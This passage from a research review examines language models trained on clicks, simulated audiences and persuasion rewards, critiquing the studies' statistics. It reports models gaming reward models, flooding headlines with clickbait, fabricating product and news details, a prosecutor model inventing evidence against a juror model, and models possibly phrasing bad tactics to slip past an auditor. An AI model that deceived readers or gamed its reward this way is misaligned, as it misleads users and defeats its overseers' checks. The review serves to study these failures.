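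| Reinforcement learning with a reward model that also estimates its own uncertainty | +80 | +34.03% |

Clicks and expert-rated usefulness rose together at every step, and the best version offered 0.8 more useful suggestions per conversation than the baseline. This is good evidence that training on clicks can improve both clicks and human ratings. It would be stronger if the experts had not seen a model's scores before giving their own, because those scores may have influenced them.

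For reinforcement learning, Yin and colleagues combined the click-trained reward model with rules on length, language and repetition, a language model's check for meaningless suggestions, a general-purpose reward model, and a penalty on text that the starting model was unlikely to produce. Without that penalty, the usefulness gain fell from 80 to 40, and the model sometimes produced malformed strings that scored well. Without the click-trained reward model, the gain fell to 44. So clicks contained information about what the experts judged useful, but clicks alone would probably have given a much worse result.

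Yin and colleagues may have gained more from click data partly because of how they chose pairs for the reward model. Users tend to click the first suggestion, so a click on a later one is better evidence of preference. The team therefore kept only cases where someone clicked a later suggestion, and used one shown above it as the rejected option.

Even so, the reward model learned some crude associations. After a request for ten questions about computers, it gave "Make it more specific to a particular type of computer" a score of 3.34, but "Can you focus on a particular type of computer?" only 0.14. It also gave "Make it more concise" a positive score after unrelated requests. Yin and colleagues think these associations reflect real patterns in what users click, but a model that learned to exploit them could fill every conversation with the same few commands. The best reward model's accuracy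 also fell from 67.7% to 59.0% on suggestions from a model already trained to score highly on such a reward model. Errors on unfamiliar text like this can lead to overoptimisation.

### Variety and fit

In *Beyond Quality*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2025) trained DIVER, a headline model for ads on the Chinese content platform Xiaohongshu, to write a varied set of headlines at once. The reward averages five scores: diversity, quality, predicted CTR, the number of headlines and correct formatting. The diversity score rises when the headlines share few phrases and use many of 16 predefined styles, which differ in directness, emoji use and rhetorical form. The quality score comes from a classifier trained on headlines that people had labelled as good or not.

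Removing only the diversity score made the headlines more repetitive and cut the share of styles they covered from 63% to 49%, while an automatic measure of faithfulness to the ad barely changed (from 76.7 to 77.0). Without only the quality score, the headlines shared fewer phrases but had less to do with the ad's content. Removing only the CTR score made the headlines slightly more repetitive, the opposite of what one might expect from Baidu's results. Optimising for predicted clicks seems to reduce variety when it is the only goal, but not necessarily when another score rewards variety.

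In a live test, DIVER raised click-through rate by 1.4% and advertiser value, the platform's main measure of advertising performance, by 4.0%. But the platform generated 30 headlines per ad and showed each user the one closest to their profile. The gain therefore combines better headlines with better matching, and a diverse set is useful mainly because it gives the platform more headlines to choose from for each user. Training used human labels, but Wang, Yan and colleagues report only automatic scores for the final headlines, so it isn't known whether readers would have rated them higher.

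In *CTR-Driven Advertising Image Generation with Multimodal Large Language Models*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write descriptions of ad backgrounds, which an image generator then painted behind product photographs. A reward model trained on clicks picked the better of two images 58.6% of the time, which is about as accurate as AdLlama's reward model was for text. The researchers used the reward model's choices to train the description writer with direct preference optimisation (DPO).

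Advertising professionals then judged whether the product and background went together in images for 1,000 products. They said yes for 84.2% of products before click training and 59.7% after five rounds of DPO. The model had learned that some backgrounds attract clicks and began using them with products they did not suit. In the paper's example, a sporty background that suits athletic shoes appears behind cosmetics.

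In a one-week live test with over 10 million impressions, the DPO model's images had a CTR 5.7% higher than those of the model before click training. The human evaluation, in which the DPO model did worse, did not cover the same set of images. Professionals had screened out mismatched images before the live test, so the gain applies only to images that passed a human check, and the test cannot show whether the mismatched ones would have attracted more or fewer clicks.

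Chen and colleagues reduced the mismatch by adding training pairs that keep the background description the same but change the product. These pairs teach the model to give a description a higher probability for the product it suits than for a different or partly hidden product. With them, the match rate after five rounds was 79.8%, and the live CTR gain was 7.4%, larger than with DPO alone. The added pairs limited the decline in match rate caused by optimising for clicks without reducing clicks, though the match rate was still below where it had started.

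### Engagement from text that few people notice

Engagement can rise without people liking the text, or even reading it. In *The Value of AI-Generated Metadata for UGC Platforms*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2024) studied AI-written titles on a large Asian short-video platform, where titles appear in small type in a corner of the screen. The model was trained on videos with well-matched titles, not on clicks. In August 2023, about half of 2 million video producers, chosen at random, received its suggestions when they posted.

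Access to the tool raised the number of views lasting at least a few seconds by 1.6%, and total watch time by 0.9%. Zhang and colleagues attribute this mainly to the recommendation system, which uses titles to select viewers for each video. Without the tool, 59% of videos had a title, and the tool raised that share by 24 percentage points. The system could then match more videos to people likely to enjoy them, so the extra viewing would mostly reflect interest in the videos rather than in the writing.

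For videos whose producers would have written a title anyway, the AI title reduced these views by an estimated 37.9%. Zhang and colleagues infer that the AI titles were generally of lower quality than human ones, but quality here means usefulness to the recommendation system. A title full of searchable terms might help the system but annoy a reader. Videos did better when producers heavily revised the AI title, although producers who take that trouble may also make better videos. The researchers surveyed 1,925 producers, some of whom said the tool inspired them to write better titles. Like Meta's advertisers, these producers are the text's publishers rather than its intended readers.

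### What a live test settles

A well-run live test with random assignment shows whether a change increased clicks among the people who saw it, on that platform and during that period. A reward model that is right 57% of the time cannot establish this. A live test can also measure what people do after they click. *Creative4U* (2025) describes a system that chooses among existing ad images, which its developers tested for a month against a standard selection algorithm. With the platform's usual ranking system switched on, the click-through rate rose by 1.32%, but the conversion rate, which tracks whether people go on to take the action the advertiser wants, rose by only 0.35%. This is still more reassuring than the click-through rate alone, because the extra clicks did not come at the expense of conversions.

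Conversions still don't measure whether people regret clicking or buying. A platform can ask them, or record how quickly they leave the page and how often they return goods. To check an ad's accuracy, someone has to compare it with the product, because people who click and leave, or never click, may not learn that the ad was wrong.

Trust is harder to measure because a loss of trust can also affect the comparison group. AdLlama's test assigned advertisers to groups, so the same Facebook user could see ads from both. If misleading ads made users more suspicious of all ads, clicks would fall in both groups, and the difference between them might not change. For the same reason, the test could not show whether AdLlama affected how often users came back to Facebook.

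To measure that, a platform has to assign users rather than advertisers to groups, keep each user in the same group, and wait. Ten weeks may not be long enough, since Facebook's experiment with its clickbait protections had opposite results after one month and after two years.

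## Headlines tested on both clicks and human raters

Meta, Baidu and the shopping platforms could show new text to real audiences, but they rarely asked those audiences what they thought of it. Headline researchers can ask raters about anything a model writes, but they usually can't show it to real audiences. Much of their click data comes from a single American publisher, whose tests ended in 2015.

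### The Upworthy archive

From January 24, 2013 to April 30, 2015, Upworthy ran a randomised test for every article it published. Matias, Munger and colleagues (2021) released the results of all 32,487 tests in *The Upworthy Research Archive*. The tests compared 150,817 "packages", each a headline with an image, which visitors saw 538 million times and clicked 8.2 million times. On average, each package was seen about 3,600 times, and the overall click-through rate was 1.5%.

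Large technology companies run more experiments than this but seldom publish them. According to Matias (2024), the archive may still be the largest open collection of randomised trials in the social sciences. It is especially useful for training language models because it includes each headline's wording, and two headlines shown for the same article over the same period make a natural training pair.

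Researchers used the archive to study wording before they used it to train models. *Negativity drives online news consumption* found in 22,743 tests that negative words raised click rates and positive words lowered them. *The Language That Drives Engagement* checked its measures of wording against human judgement, then tested which of them affected clicks. More recently, both Ye and colleagues and Jung and An studied whether language models can predict the winning headline, and *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026) examines whether model predictions can replace a live test.

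Upworthy's writers entered only the headlines they expected to do best, with no plain headline as a control, so a model trained on the archive learns mostly from comparisons between attention-seeking headlines. *When curiosity gaps backfire* (Aubin Le Quéré and Matias, 2025) gives an early example of Upworthy's style. A video captioned "Zach Wahls Speaks About Family" drew 17 million views after the founders renamed it "Two Lesbians Had a Baby and This is What They Got". Other publishers copied the style, and in 2016 Facebook announced that it would show such headlines to fewer people.

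The tests also ran on Upworthy's own website, so the people clicking were already its visitors, though Jung and An's instructions to their model judges call them Facebook users. Some packages sat at the bottom of a page, where many visitors would never have seen them. Editors watched the results come in and stopped a test when they were satisfied, which tends to exaggerate the winner's lead. Because packages could differ in both image and headline, a fair comparison of wording requires two packages with the same image.

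After publication, a researcher noticed a more serious fault. In some tests, the number of times each version was shown varied more than random assignment should produce. In *Author Correction*, Matias, Munger and colleagues (2024) traced the problem to 7,004 tests, or 22% of the archive, between June 25, 2013 and January 10, 2014. They suspect a web cache, which stores copies of pages to cope with heavy traffic. Upworthy's software chose a headline at random, but the cache probably served that copy to everyone until it expired, then fetched another. One headline might therefore have been shown to morning visitors and another to afternoon visitors.

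Matias and colleagues advise researchers to leave these tests out of any causal analysis. Seven teams that had already published causal findings reran their analyses without them, and according to Matias no finding changed materially. He adds that changing a few thousand experiments is unlikely to overturn a result based on more than 25,000. This suggests that the average effects hold, but the winner of any single test from those months may have led because of timing.

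### "Shocking" in almost half of all headlines

Wang and colleagues at Yale worked with 23,437 Upworthy headlines. Their baseline used DPO, with the preferred headline in each pair chosen by test results. *From What Works to Why It Works*, the 2026 version of their paper, reports in its abstract that the share of generated headlines containing "shocking" rose from 0.7% to 43.7%. Hyperbole increased and vocabulary narrowed. In slides from February 2026, Sudhir reports that clickbait phrases became 10 to 25 times as common. The model overused five words and stopped using many rare ones.

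A word does not need a large effect on clicks for this to happen. A rise from 0.7% to 43.7% multiplies the odds of seeing "shocking" by about 110. Under the best solution described earlier, which multiplies each text's probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, that takes a reward lead of

$$\beta \ln 110 \approx 4.7\beta.$$

At $\beta = 0.1$, the lead is 0.47 points, which corresponds to winning 62% of comparisons under the Bradley-Terry model. So training could produce an increase of this size if headlines with "shocking" won 62% of comparisons that would otherwise be even. This calculation only illustrates how readers' preference for a word can lead the model to use it more often. It assumes that the word always gives the same advantage and that training reaches the best solution.

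### Training with reasons

Wang and colleagues' remedy is to give the model explanations of why headlines win, along with the results. They call it knowledge-guided alignment.

The researchers first show a reasoning model small batches of headline pairs and ask why one headline did better than the other. ScienceBlog's *AI That Asks “Why” Writes Better Headlines* gives examples of the answers, such as that emotional framing creates urgency or that concrete details build credibility. An explanation that is plausible for a few pairs may be wrong in general, so the researchers test each one by its effect on the quality of generated headlines across the whole training set. They then search over combinations of the surviving explanations for the best set, write it as a block of text, $K$, and condition the DPO training on it.

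If $K$ simply forms part of the prompt, the best solution becomes

$$\pi^*(y \mid x, K) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x, K)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The reward still pushes towards the same headlines, but $K$ can change the direction of the shift because training now starts from what the model would write after reading $K$. If the explanations made the starting model write "shocking" in 0.1% of headlines instead of 0.7%, the same 110-fold increase in odds would bring the share to about 10% instead of 44%.

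Explanations do not automatically discourage clickbait. The hypotheses that Wang and colleagues mention include curiosity gaps, where a headline withholds something to make people click. *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (2026) describes another automated system, which produced the hypothesis that headlines are more engaging if they contain shocking elements or words such as "secret" and "exclusive". These hypotheses may well be true of clicks, so if validation used only predicted clicks, they could pass and become instructions to write the headlines the method is supposed to prevent. Whether the method prevents clickbait therefore depends heavily on how the researchers score "generation quality".

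Wang and colleagues report that knowledge-guided training reduced clickbait, hyperbole and the loss of vocabulary, although it targeted none of them explicitly. They also tried human expertise, a language model's untested ideas, four other hypothesis generators and a direct penalty on clickbait, but none of these improved every measure. Knowledge-guided training had its largest advantage when training data was scarce, and Sudhir reports much higher engagement performance with only 25% of the tests. That makes sense, because with few tests a model can easily learn to favour a word that did well by chance.

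### What the raters chose

In the 2026 version, human evaluators preferred the knowledge-guided headlines 38% of the time and headlines from standard training 31.5% of the time (p < 0.001). The gap was larger in the December 2025 version. According to ScienceBlog, about 150 participants chose the knowledge-guided headline as best 44% of the time, and chose the standard AI headline and the human original around 30% of the time each.

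Among choices that went to one of the two AI headlines, the knowledge-guided share therefore fell from about 60% to 55%. The 2026 abstract doesn't explain the change, which could come from different raters, different headlines or a revised method. The later result is safer to use. Even so, a 6.5-point gap needs about 1,800 independent choices to reach p < 0.001. With 150 raters, that would be 12 choices each, and a test that treated each rater's choices as independent would overstate the certainty of the result.

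"Best" and "preferred" suggest a question about overall preference, not accuracy or satisfaction after reading. Neither word makes clear whether participants had read the articles. Participants did describe the standard AI headlines as catchy but suspicious, and said the headlines felt like traps, but anyone who hadn't read the articles couldn't check whether the headlines were misleading.

The evidence that the knowledge-guided headlines increase engagement is weaker than the evidence that human raters prefer them. Sudhir (2026), in *Improving GenAI Content by Teaching AI the Why*, says that the method outperforms standard ones "in improving engagement". However, Upworthy shut down its testing system years ago, so its original audience cannot have clicked on the new headlines. Sudhir's slides mention no new live test, but refer to "catchiness scores", on which the model scored 12% to 25%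 before training. These scores almost certainly come from a model, so the claimed gain in clicks is a prediction.

In the December version, the headlines from standard training were about as popular with human raters as the human originals. If the 2026 raters also chose among three headlines, the originals got the remaining 30.5%, one point less than standard training. So after fine-tuning on clicks, people liked the model's headlines about as much as those by Upworthy's writers, but the text became visibly more repetitive and exaggerated. Fine-tuning may still have improved on the untrained model, which these figures don't include.

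Raters could easily have missed the repetition, because a person comparing one headline from each source sees the word "shocking" at most once from the trained model, and it may suit that article. A page of ten headlines from the same model would contain the word more than four times on average. Before training, only about one such page in fifteen would have contained it. Counting words across many headlines reveals this problem better than any number of votes on single headlines.

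### Scoring sensation and clickbait

Researchers had seen headline models exploit their scores before large language models were common. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Clickbait?*, wanted to generate sensational Chinese headlines, so they trained a scorer to distinguish news headlines that had attracted many comments from headlines written by a summarisation model. The scorer agreed with human labels 65% of the time on a balanced test, where guessing would give about 50%. Because a model wrote all the non-sensational examples, the scorer may partly have learned to recognise human writing.

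When the researchers trained a headline model to maximise this score, it produced a line that translates as "Ten design principles for wearable devices, this message message pity introduction". The scorer gave it 0.99996 out of 1. To prevent this, Xu and colleagues mixed reinforcement learning with imitation of human headlines, using the loss

$$(1-\alpha)L_{\mathrm{RL}} + \alpha L_{\mathrm{imitation}},$$

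where $\alpha$ is the scorer's rating of the human headline for the same article. The model mostly imitated headlines that were already sensational, and relied on the scorer when the human headline was plain.

Ten annotators then judged headlines for 50 articles. Asked "Is the headline sensational?", they said yes for 60.8% of the new model's headlines, compared with 42.6% for the summarisation model and 57.8% for the human originals. In a separate task, they judged 79.4% of the new model's headlines fluent, against 80% for the summarisation model. The new model therefore scored highest on sensationalism, which it was trained to produce but which many editors would count as a fault. The annotators weren't asked whether the headlines were accurate or whether they liked them.

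Aperstein, Halifa and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-guided headline rewriting for clickability enhancement without clickbait*, try to separate attraction from clickbait. They argue that clickbait uses ordinary journalistic devices to excess. A question can frame a real uncertainty or imply something false, and a headline can leave out a detail or hide the whole point. Their system therefore uses two scorers while a language model rewrites a headline, and needs no further training of the language model itself. At each step, the system gives a possible next word $w$ the score

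$$\log p(w) + \lambda_{\mathrm{pos}} A(w) - \lambda_{\mathrm{neg}} C(w).$$

Here $p(w)$ is the language model's probability for the word $w$, $A(w)$ measures how strongly the partial headline uses the desired devices once $w$ is added, and $C(w)$ is the predicted probability that this extended headline is clickbait. Raising $\lambda_{\mathrm{neg}}$ should make the headline more restrained while keeping its appeal.

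The difficulty is that the two scorers' training data included no headlines that were both attractive and acceptable, which is the kind the system is meant to write. Aperstein and colleagues took neutral Reuters headlines and had GPT-4o-mini turn each into clickbait, using up to three named tactics. They labelled the neutral headlines as having no engaging devices, so every example of an engaging device was also an example of clickbait. The clickbait scorer separated clickbait from neutral headlines almost perfectly on unseen examples, with a score above 0.99 where 0.5 is guessing, but Aperstein and colleagues acknowledge that this is to be expected with artificial data.

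The published rewrites are mixed. For a neutral headline about Lockheed Martin winning a $450 million Pentagon contract, the system without clickbait control produced "What is Behind the Pentagon's $450 Million Investment in Lockheed Martin?" With control, it produced "Lockheed Martin Lands Lucrative Pentagon Deal: But at What Cost to Taxpayers?" The controlled version drops the figure and adds an insinuation, so it hardly seems more restrained. The controlled headline for a story about a gambling boom in Venezuela also included the phrase "Frenzied Quest for Luck."

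One possible reason is that the control is fairly weak. The examples use $\lambda_{\mathrm{neg}}=1$, and since $C(w)$ lies between 0 and 1, the penalty can change the relative weight of two words by a factor of at most 2.7 at each step. A larger $\lambda_{\mathrm{neg}}$ might work better, but choosing it well would require human ratings and real clicks, which Aperstein and colleagues leave to future work. Wang and colleagues found that penalising clickbait directly did not improve every measure, which is another reason for caution.

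### The same headlines, different questions

In a survey of 624 Romanian students, the result depended heavily on the question asked. For *Are ChatGPT-Generated Headlines Better Attention Grabbers than Human-Authored Ones?* (2024), Gherheș, Fărcașiu and Cernicova-Buca took 100 articles published with clickbait headlines. ChatGPT wrote a clickbait headline and an informative headline for each article from its text, without seeing the original headline. Each student judged ten sets of three headlines without knowing that a model had written any of them. *AI vs. Human-Authored Headlines* (2025), apparently based on the same survey, reports answers to more of the questions.

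| What the students chose | AI clickbait | AI informative | Human clickbait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arouses curiosity | 37.5% | 33.3% | 29.2% |
| Article they would read | 30.1% | 40.5% | 29.4% |
| Best reflects the article | 20.6% | 50.9% | 28.5% |
| Clearest | 22.4% | 48.7% | 28.8% |
| Honest | 19.8% | 51.8% | 28.4% |
| Misleading | 44.7% | 23.3% | 32.0% |

AI-written clickbait headlines did best on curiosity but worse on every other measure. The same model wrote both AI versions from the same articles, so the difference between them comes from the style of headline rather than the writer. A developer who asked raters only about curiosity would train the model towards clickbait, while one who asked which article they would read would train it towards informative headlines, even though both questions seem like reasonable substitutes for clicks.

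The survey is much weaker evidence on whether AI writes better headlines than people. Gherheș and colleagues report that over 70% of participants preferred AI headlines, but two of the three options were AI-written, so random choices would have given 67%. The human headlines were all clickbait, so there were no informative human headlines to compare with the informative AI ones.

The students hadn't read the articles, so they could judge only how honest a headline looked. A sober headline that misreported its article could have scored well. When asked about clickbait in general, 54.5% said frequent use would greatly reduce their trust in a publication, and about 60% said they would be likely or very likely to avoid such a publication. But 25% said they often or very often choose an article with a clickbait headline over one with an informative headline.

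These are stated intentions, and the survey recorded no clicks. The students' answers about curiosity might predict clicks better than their answers about what they would read, since a click can be impulsive. But stated attraction can also predict clicks poorly, as Ye and colleagues found with Upworthy headlines.

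## Models trained to win over simulated audiences

Click data exists only for published text, but a language model prompted to play a reader can react to any text at almost no cost. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) used such simulated audiences to train models to sell products, win votes and attract likes, then checked whether the trained models had become less honest. They conclude that small gains in appeal come with large increases in deception. Their results support this well for one model writing social media posts, but much less well in other cases.

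### Learning from twenty film characters

El and Zou trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to write sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign speeches from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. For each task, they used 1,024 sources for training and another 1,024 for testing, and they prompted the models to stay faithful to the source.

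For each source, the model being trained wrote two messages. GPT-4o mini then played 20 characters, each of whom commented on both and chose which product to buy, which candidate to vote for or which post to like. DeepLearning.AI's *Training For Engagement Can Degrade Alignment* (2026) notes that the characters came from films. They include Dorothy from Kansas and a washed-up actor from *Galaxy Quest*.

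El and Zou compared two ways of learning from these reactions. Rejection fine-tuning keeps the message that most characters chose, along with the reasoning the model wrote before it, and trains the model to reproduce both. If $a$ is the source and $m_y$ the winning output, the loss is

$$L_{\mathrm{RFT}} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi(m_y \mid a)\big].$$

Text feedback also trains the model to predict the comment $t_i$ that each character made about the pair:

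$$L_{\mathrm{TFB}} = L_{\mathrm{RFT}} - \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i=1}^{20} \log \pi(t_i \mid a, m_1, m_2)\Big],$$

with $\lambda = 1$. A vote applies to a whole message, whereas a comment can identify the part that worked.

This is fairly light optimisation. Even with a perfectly consistent audience, a model that always matched the better of two drafts would beat a fresh draft from the untrained model only about two times in three.

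### Gains and harms by model

The table gives each trained model's share of wins against its untrained version, where 50% is a tie.

| Task | Model | Rejection fine-tuning | Text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.1% | 50.5% |
| Sales | Llama | 56.3% | 55.9% |
| Elections | Qwen | 52.4% | 53.0% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.2% | 54.9% |
| Social media | Qwen | 55.4% | 57.5% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.8% | 52.4% |

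El and Zou describe these gains as higher sales, vote share and engagement, but the study involved no real purchases, votes or clicks. The simulated characters also had to choose one of the two messages, while real shoppers can buy neither product, so a 56.3% share of wins doesn't mean 6.3% more sales.

El and Zou measured harm by giving GPT-4o each message with its source and asking a yes-or-no question, which they call a probe. The next table shows the percentage of messages GPT-4o flagged.

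| Probe | Model | Untrained | Rejection fine-tuning | Text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | Qwen | 0.91% | 1.43% | 1.27% |
| Sales: misrepresentation | Llama | 2.28% | 2.41% | 2.60% |
| Elections: disinformation | Qwen | 5.70% | 6.97% | 7.23% |
| Elections: disinformation | Llama | 5.08% | 6.41% | 6.41% |
| Elections: populism | Qwen | 26.69% | 30.01% | 29.87% |
| Elections: populism | Llama | 23.02% | 24.45% | 24.97% |
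| Social media: disinformation | Qwen | 1.66% | 3.97% | 4.79% |
| Social media: disinformation | Llama | 7.78% | 6.64% | 5.53% |
| Social media: unsafe encouragement | Qwen | 1.60% | 1.69% | 1.86% |
| Social media: unsafe encouragement | Llama | 0.98% | 1.24% | 1.37% |

Rates rose in 18 of the 20 comparisons with an untrained model. Both exceptions were in Llama's social media posts, where disinformation fell by 15% with rejection fine-tuning and 29% with text feedback. Llama started with far more disinformation than Qwen, but after text feedback both models had rates of roughly 5%.

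Two of the three trade-offs in the paper's abstract combine results from different training runs. The 6.3% gain in sales comes from Llama with rejection fine-tuning, but the 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing comes from Llama with text feedback. Rejection fine-tuning raised Llama's misrepresentation by only 5.7%. For elections, the 4.9% gain comes from Llama with text feedback, while the increases of 22.3% in disinformation and 12.5% in populism come from Qwen with rejection fine-tuning, which gained only 2.4 points. The social media figures, including the 188.6% increase in disinformation, all come from Qwen with text feedback. El and Zou kept the same pairings in the abstract listed for ICML 2026, a machine learning conference.

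The relative increases also make some very small changes look large. Qwen's sales misrepresentation rose by 57% with rejection fine-tuning, which means about 15 flagged pitches in 1,024 instead of 9, and the model won almost no extra comparisons. A reader of Language Log's post on the paper (2025) mocked the "spurious precision" of the 188.6% figure. That figure represents a rise from about 17 flagged posts to 49. Both this rise and Qwen's rise to about 41 flagged posts with rejection fine-tuning are too large to be explained by chance. If the messages are treated as independent samples, no other increase in the table is statistically significant on its own. El and Zou report standard deviations, but these come from running each probe three times on the same messages, so they leave out chance variation in the messages a model wrote.

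The increases across tasks are stronger evidence together than any of the smaller ones alone, but the pattern was less consistent with a different audience. El and Zou repeated the experiment with characters defined by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. Misrepresentation and populism again rose in every case, but rates on the other three probes fell in 7 of 12 cases. With text feedback, Qwen's win rate in sales was higher than with the film characters (57.8% compared with 50.5%), but misrepresentation rose by less (6% compared with 40%).

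El and Zou also report strong correlations between gains and harms in 8 of 10 cases with the film characters. Each case is one model on one probe, so its correlation uses at most three points (the untrained model and its two trained versions).

### What the probes count

The misrepresentation probe uses GPT-4o to check whether the text recommends, justifies or minimises conduct that would probably count as unfair competition or a deceptive commercial practice. El and Zou based this wording on US consumer protection law. The probe doesn't directly test whether a pitch contradicts the product description. Inventing a feature can itself be a deceptive practice, but GPT-4o has to make that connection unprompted, so the probe may miss many false details.

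The disinformation probe is more precise but narrower. It flags any number or quantitative claim that is missing from the source, so it would flag a correct figure the model remembered from elsewhere but miss a false statement without a number. The populism probe detects charged phrases such as "take back". A speech can contain these without being false, so an increase in populism is a change of style that one may dislike for other reasons.

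To check the probes, El and Zou labelled ten positive and ten negative examples for each by hand. Their labels matched GPT-4o's on 18 of 20 examples for four probes, and on 16 of 20 for unsafe encouragement. This suggests the probes classify many cases reasonably well, but the sample is far too small to validate a change from 2.28% to 2.60%. If the misrepresentation probe wrongly flagged 1% of honest pitches, it would have about a 90% chance of making no mistakes on ten honest examples. At that rate, false alarms would make up roughly 40% of its flags for Llama. They would matter less if they were equally common before and after training, but a pushier style might trigger more of them.

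The paper's examples suggest one way training could produce false claims. For a Garmin watch case, the untrained model's pitch mentioned no material. The model trained with rejection fine-tuning praised "high-quality materials", and the one trained with text feedback said the case was silicone, a detail missing from the product description. For an article about a bombing in Quetta, the untrained model gave no casualty figures. The rejection fine-tuning model correctly reported at least 78 dead, while the text feedback model said 80. In both examples the untrained model avoided error by being vague. If audiences like specific details, training will encourage models to include more of them, and some will be wrong. Counting correct details as well as invented ones would show whether the trained models had become less careful or just more specific.

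### The test with people

El and Zou then tested whether the simulated gain in sales held with real people. They used the Llama model trained with text feedback, which had won 55.9% of comparisons with its untrained version when the simulated audience judged. Forty people recruited online saw pairs of pitches, one from each version in random order, and answered the question "Which description would make you more likely to buy the product?" One group of 20 judged 25 products and the other judged 24. After two people were excluded for failing attention checks and a few questions were skipped, there were 925 choices from 38 raters.

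On stated likelihood of buying, people chose the trained model's pitch 520 times, or 56.2%, which is close to the simulated result. Even treating every choice as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of about 53% to 59%, so the near-exact match is partly luck.

El and Zou report p < 0.001, but that calculation assumes the choices were independent. Each pair was judged by 19 people, and a good or bad pitch would influence all of them in the same direction. If choices about the same pair had a correlation of 0.1, the p-value would be about 0.02, and at 0.2 it would be about 0.08. The gain is probably real, but the evidence is weaker than 925 independent choices would be, and it covers only one of the trained models. El and Zou did not run the same test for speeches or posts, so they have no human result to match the largest increase in disinformation.

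While this model became more appealing, its rate of flagged misrepresentation rose from 2.28% to 2.60%. The raters could not have been expected to notice, because they saw two pitches but not the product description. Someone who reads that a watch case is made of soft, flexible silicone has no reason to doubt it, and may prefer that pitch because it sounds more informative. Raters who see only the pitches can therefore confirm a gain in appeal while missing a false claim. Adding more raters would not help, because they would still need the product description or some other knowledge of the product. The simulated customers had the same limitation when they chose between pitches, so the human result is not an independent check on honesty.

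El and Zou acknowledge that real users might recognise and punish fabrications, which could reduce the harm from training on real feedback. Users seem more likely to do this with a product they can return than with a news post they never check.

### Did false claims win the comparisons?

The title's Moloch comes from Scott Alexander's 2014 essay *Meditations on Moloch*, about situations in which competition drives everyone to give up something they value. Language Log traces the reference through the essay to an Allen Ginsberg poem. The flagged claims were too rare to explain most of the gains, although a bargain of this kind implies that dishonesty leads to success. If the trained Llama model's flagged pitches had won every comparison and the rest had tied, its share of wins would have been 51.3%, compared with an actual 55.9%. For Qwen's social media posts, the same calculation gives 52.4%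 for flagged disinformation, compared with an actual 57.5%.

Most of the gain must therefore have come from something else, perhaps clearer writing, more useful detail, or exaggeration that the probes missed. El and Zou also note that a simulated audience may favour text that resembles its own style. The human result makes this less likely to be the full explanation for sales, but it doesn't settle how well language models stand in for readers more generally.

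Some of the increase in flagged claims may also be a side effect of fine-tuning itself. Qwen's sales results seem to fit this explanation better than a trade-off between accuracy and wins, since misrepresentation rose while wins barely increased. A useful control would be a model fine-tuned in the same way on randomly chosen messages. If its false claims increased just as much, the audience's preferences would not explain the increase.

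Both messages in a training pair come from the same model, and no rival adapts to what the winner learned, so the experiment doesn't test a race to the bottom. Competition between companies might well make things worse.

### Stronger training and competitive pressure

*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct evidence that false claims can help a model win over its audience. Wei and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B to act as prosecutors in cases from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. Over three rounds, the prosecutor tried to convince a juror played by a larger Qwen model, and the main reward was the rise in the juror's stated probability of guilt. Each case came with a fixed list of evidence, so the researchers could count claims that had no basis in it.

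When the juror started at 10%, the 4B model raised that probability by 49 percentage points before training and by 86 afterwards. Fabricated claims rose from about one per case to more than six. Both increases are much larger than those El and Zou found, probably because Wei and colleagues used 100 steps of reinforcement learning rather than training the model to imitate the better of two messages. The 8B model showed the same pattern. After training, both models also fabricated more when they played a house seller and a nutritionist, two settings they had not trained on.

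Wei and colleagues then analysed 8,800 conversations, adjusting for the strength of each case and the type of prompt. The tactics most strongly associated with success included misrepresentation, false information and pressure on the juror to change its belief, but also some acceptable ones, such as logical argument. The reward did not depend on whether a tactic was acceptable. The evidence is correlational, and the result may not hold for people because the juror was a model. Persuading a juror is also different from attracting clicks.

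Studies of untrained models in simulated markets have found mixed results on competition. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) compared merchants' claims with each product's true attributes. Under pressure to win, agents given various honesty instructions still fabricated in 43% to 93% of cases, compared with 82% to 99% without such instructions. These rates are far higher than El and Zou's 1% to 3%, probably because the prompts applied pressure and the test for false claims was more direct. Only a warning about a penalty to the merchant's reputation reduced fabrication substantially, and it did so in only two of the four models.

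By contrast, *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) found no clear link between falling revenue and misleading messages. Agents whose revenue had fallen over three days had 0.85 times the odds of sending one, but the 95% confidence interval (0.28 to 2.45) is too wide to rule out a substantial effect in either direction.

Instructions also had limited effect in Wei and colleagues' experiment. Listing acceptable and unacceptable tactics in the prompt reduced bad tactics at first, but the models returned to them during training. Models taught to recognise fabrications did so almost perfectly, but still used about as many bad tactics as before.

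A reward penalty of 0.3 for each type of bad tactic worked better. After 200 steps, the number of types used per case had fallen by 57% for the 4B model and 55% for the 8B model, although persuasion improved much less than it did without the penalty. Most of the reduction was in coercive tactics rather than false or distorted claims. The same language-model auditor supplied the penalty and measured the reduction, so the models may partly have learned to phrase bad tactics in ways it did not catch.

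## Chat systems: how much people use them and what they think of them

### What a long conversation can mean

Engagement can be measured in more ways for chatbots than for headlines, because a headline gets one chance at a click, while a conversation can run for hours and resume the next day. Companies track the number of turns (a turn is one user message and the reply to it), the characters a user types, the length of a session, and whether the user returns the next day or the next month. They also count reactions such as a thumbs-up, which is recorded behaviour but also expresses an opinion, though only that of the few users who press the button.

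Conversation length is harder to interpret than a click. Someone who asks for a spreadsheet formula and gets a correct one may leave after a single turn. If the formula is wrong, they may spend ten turns getting it fixed, and the session looks ten times as engaging when judged by length. Other conversations are long because the user is enjoying a story or getting real help with a decision. In others, the user gets little out of it but finds it hard to stop, which is the moreishness that Kleinberg and colleagues describe.

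### The same conversations, measured both ways

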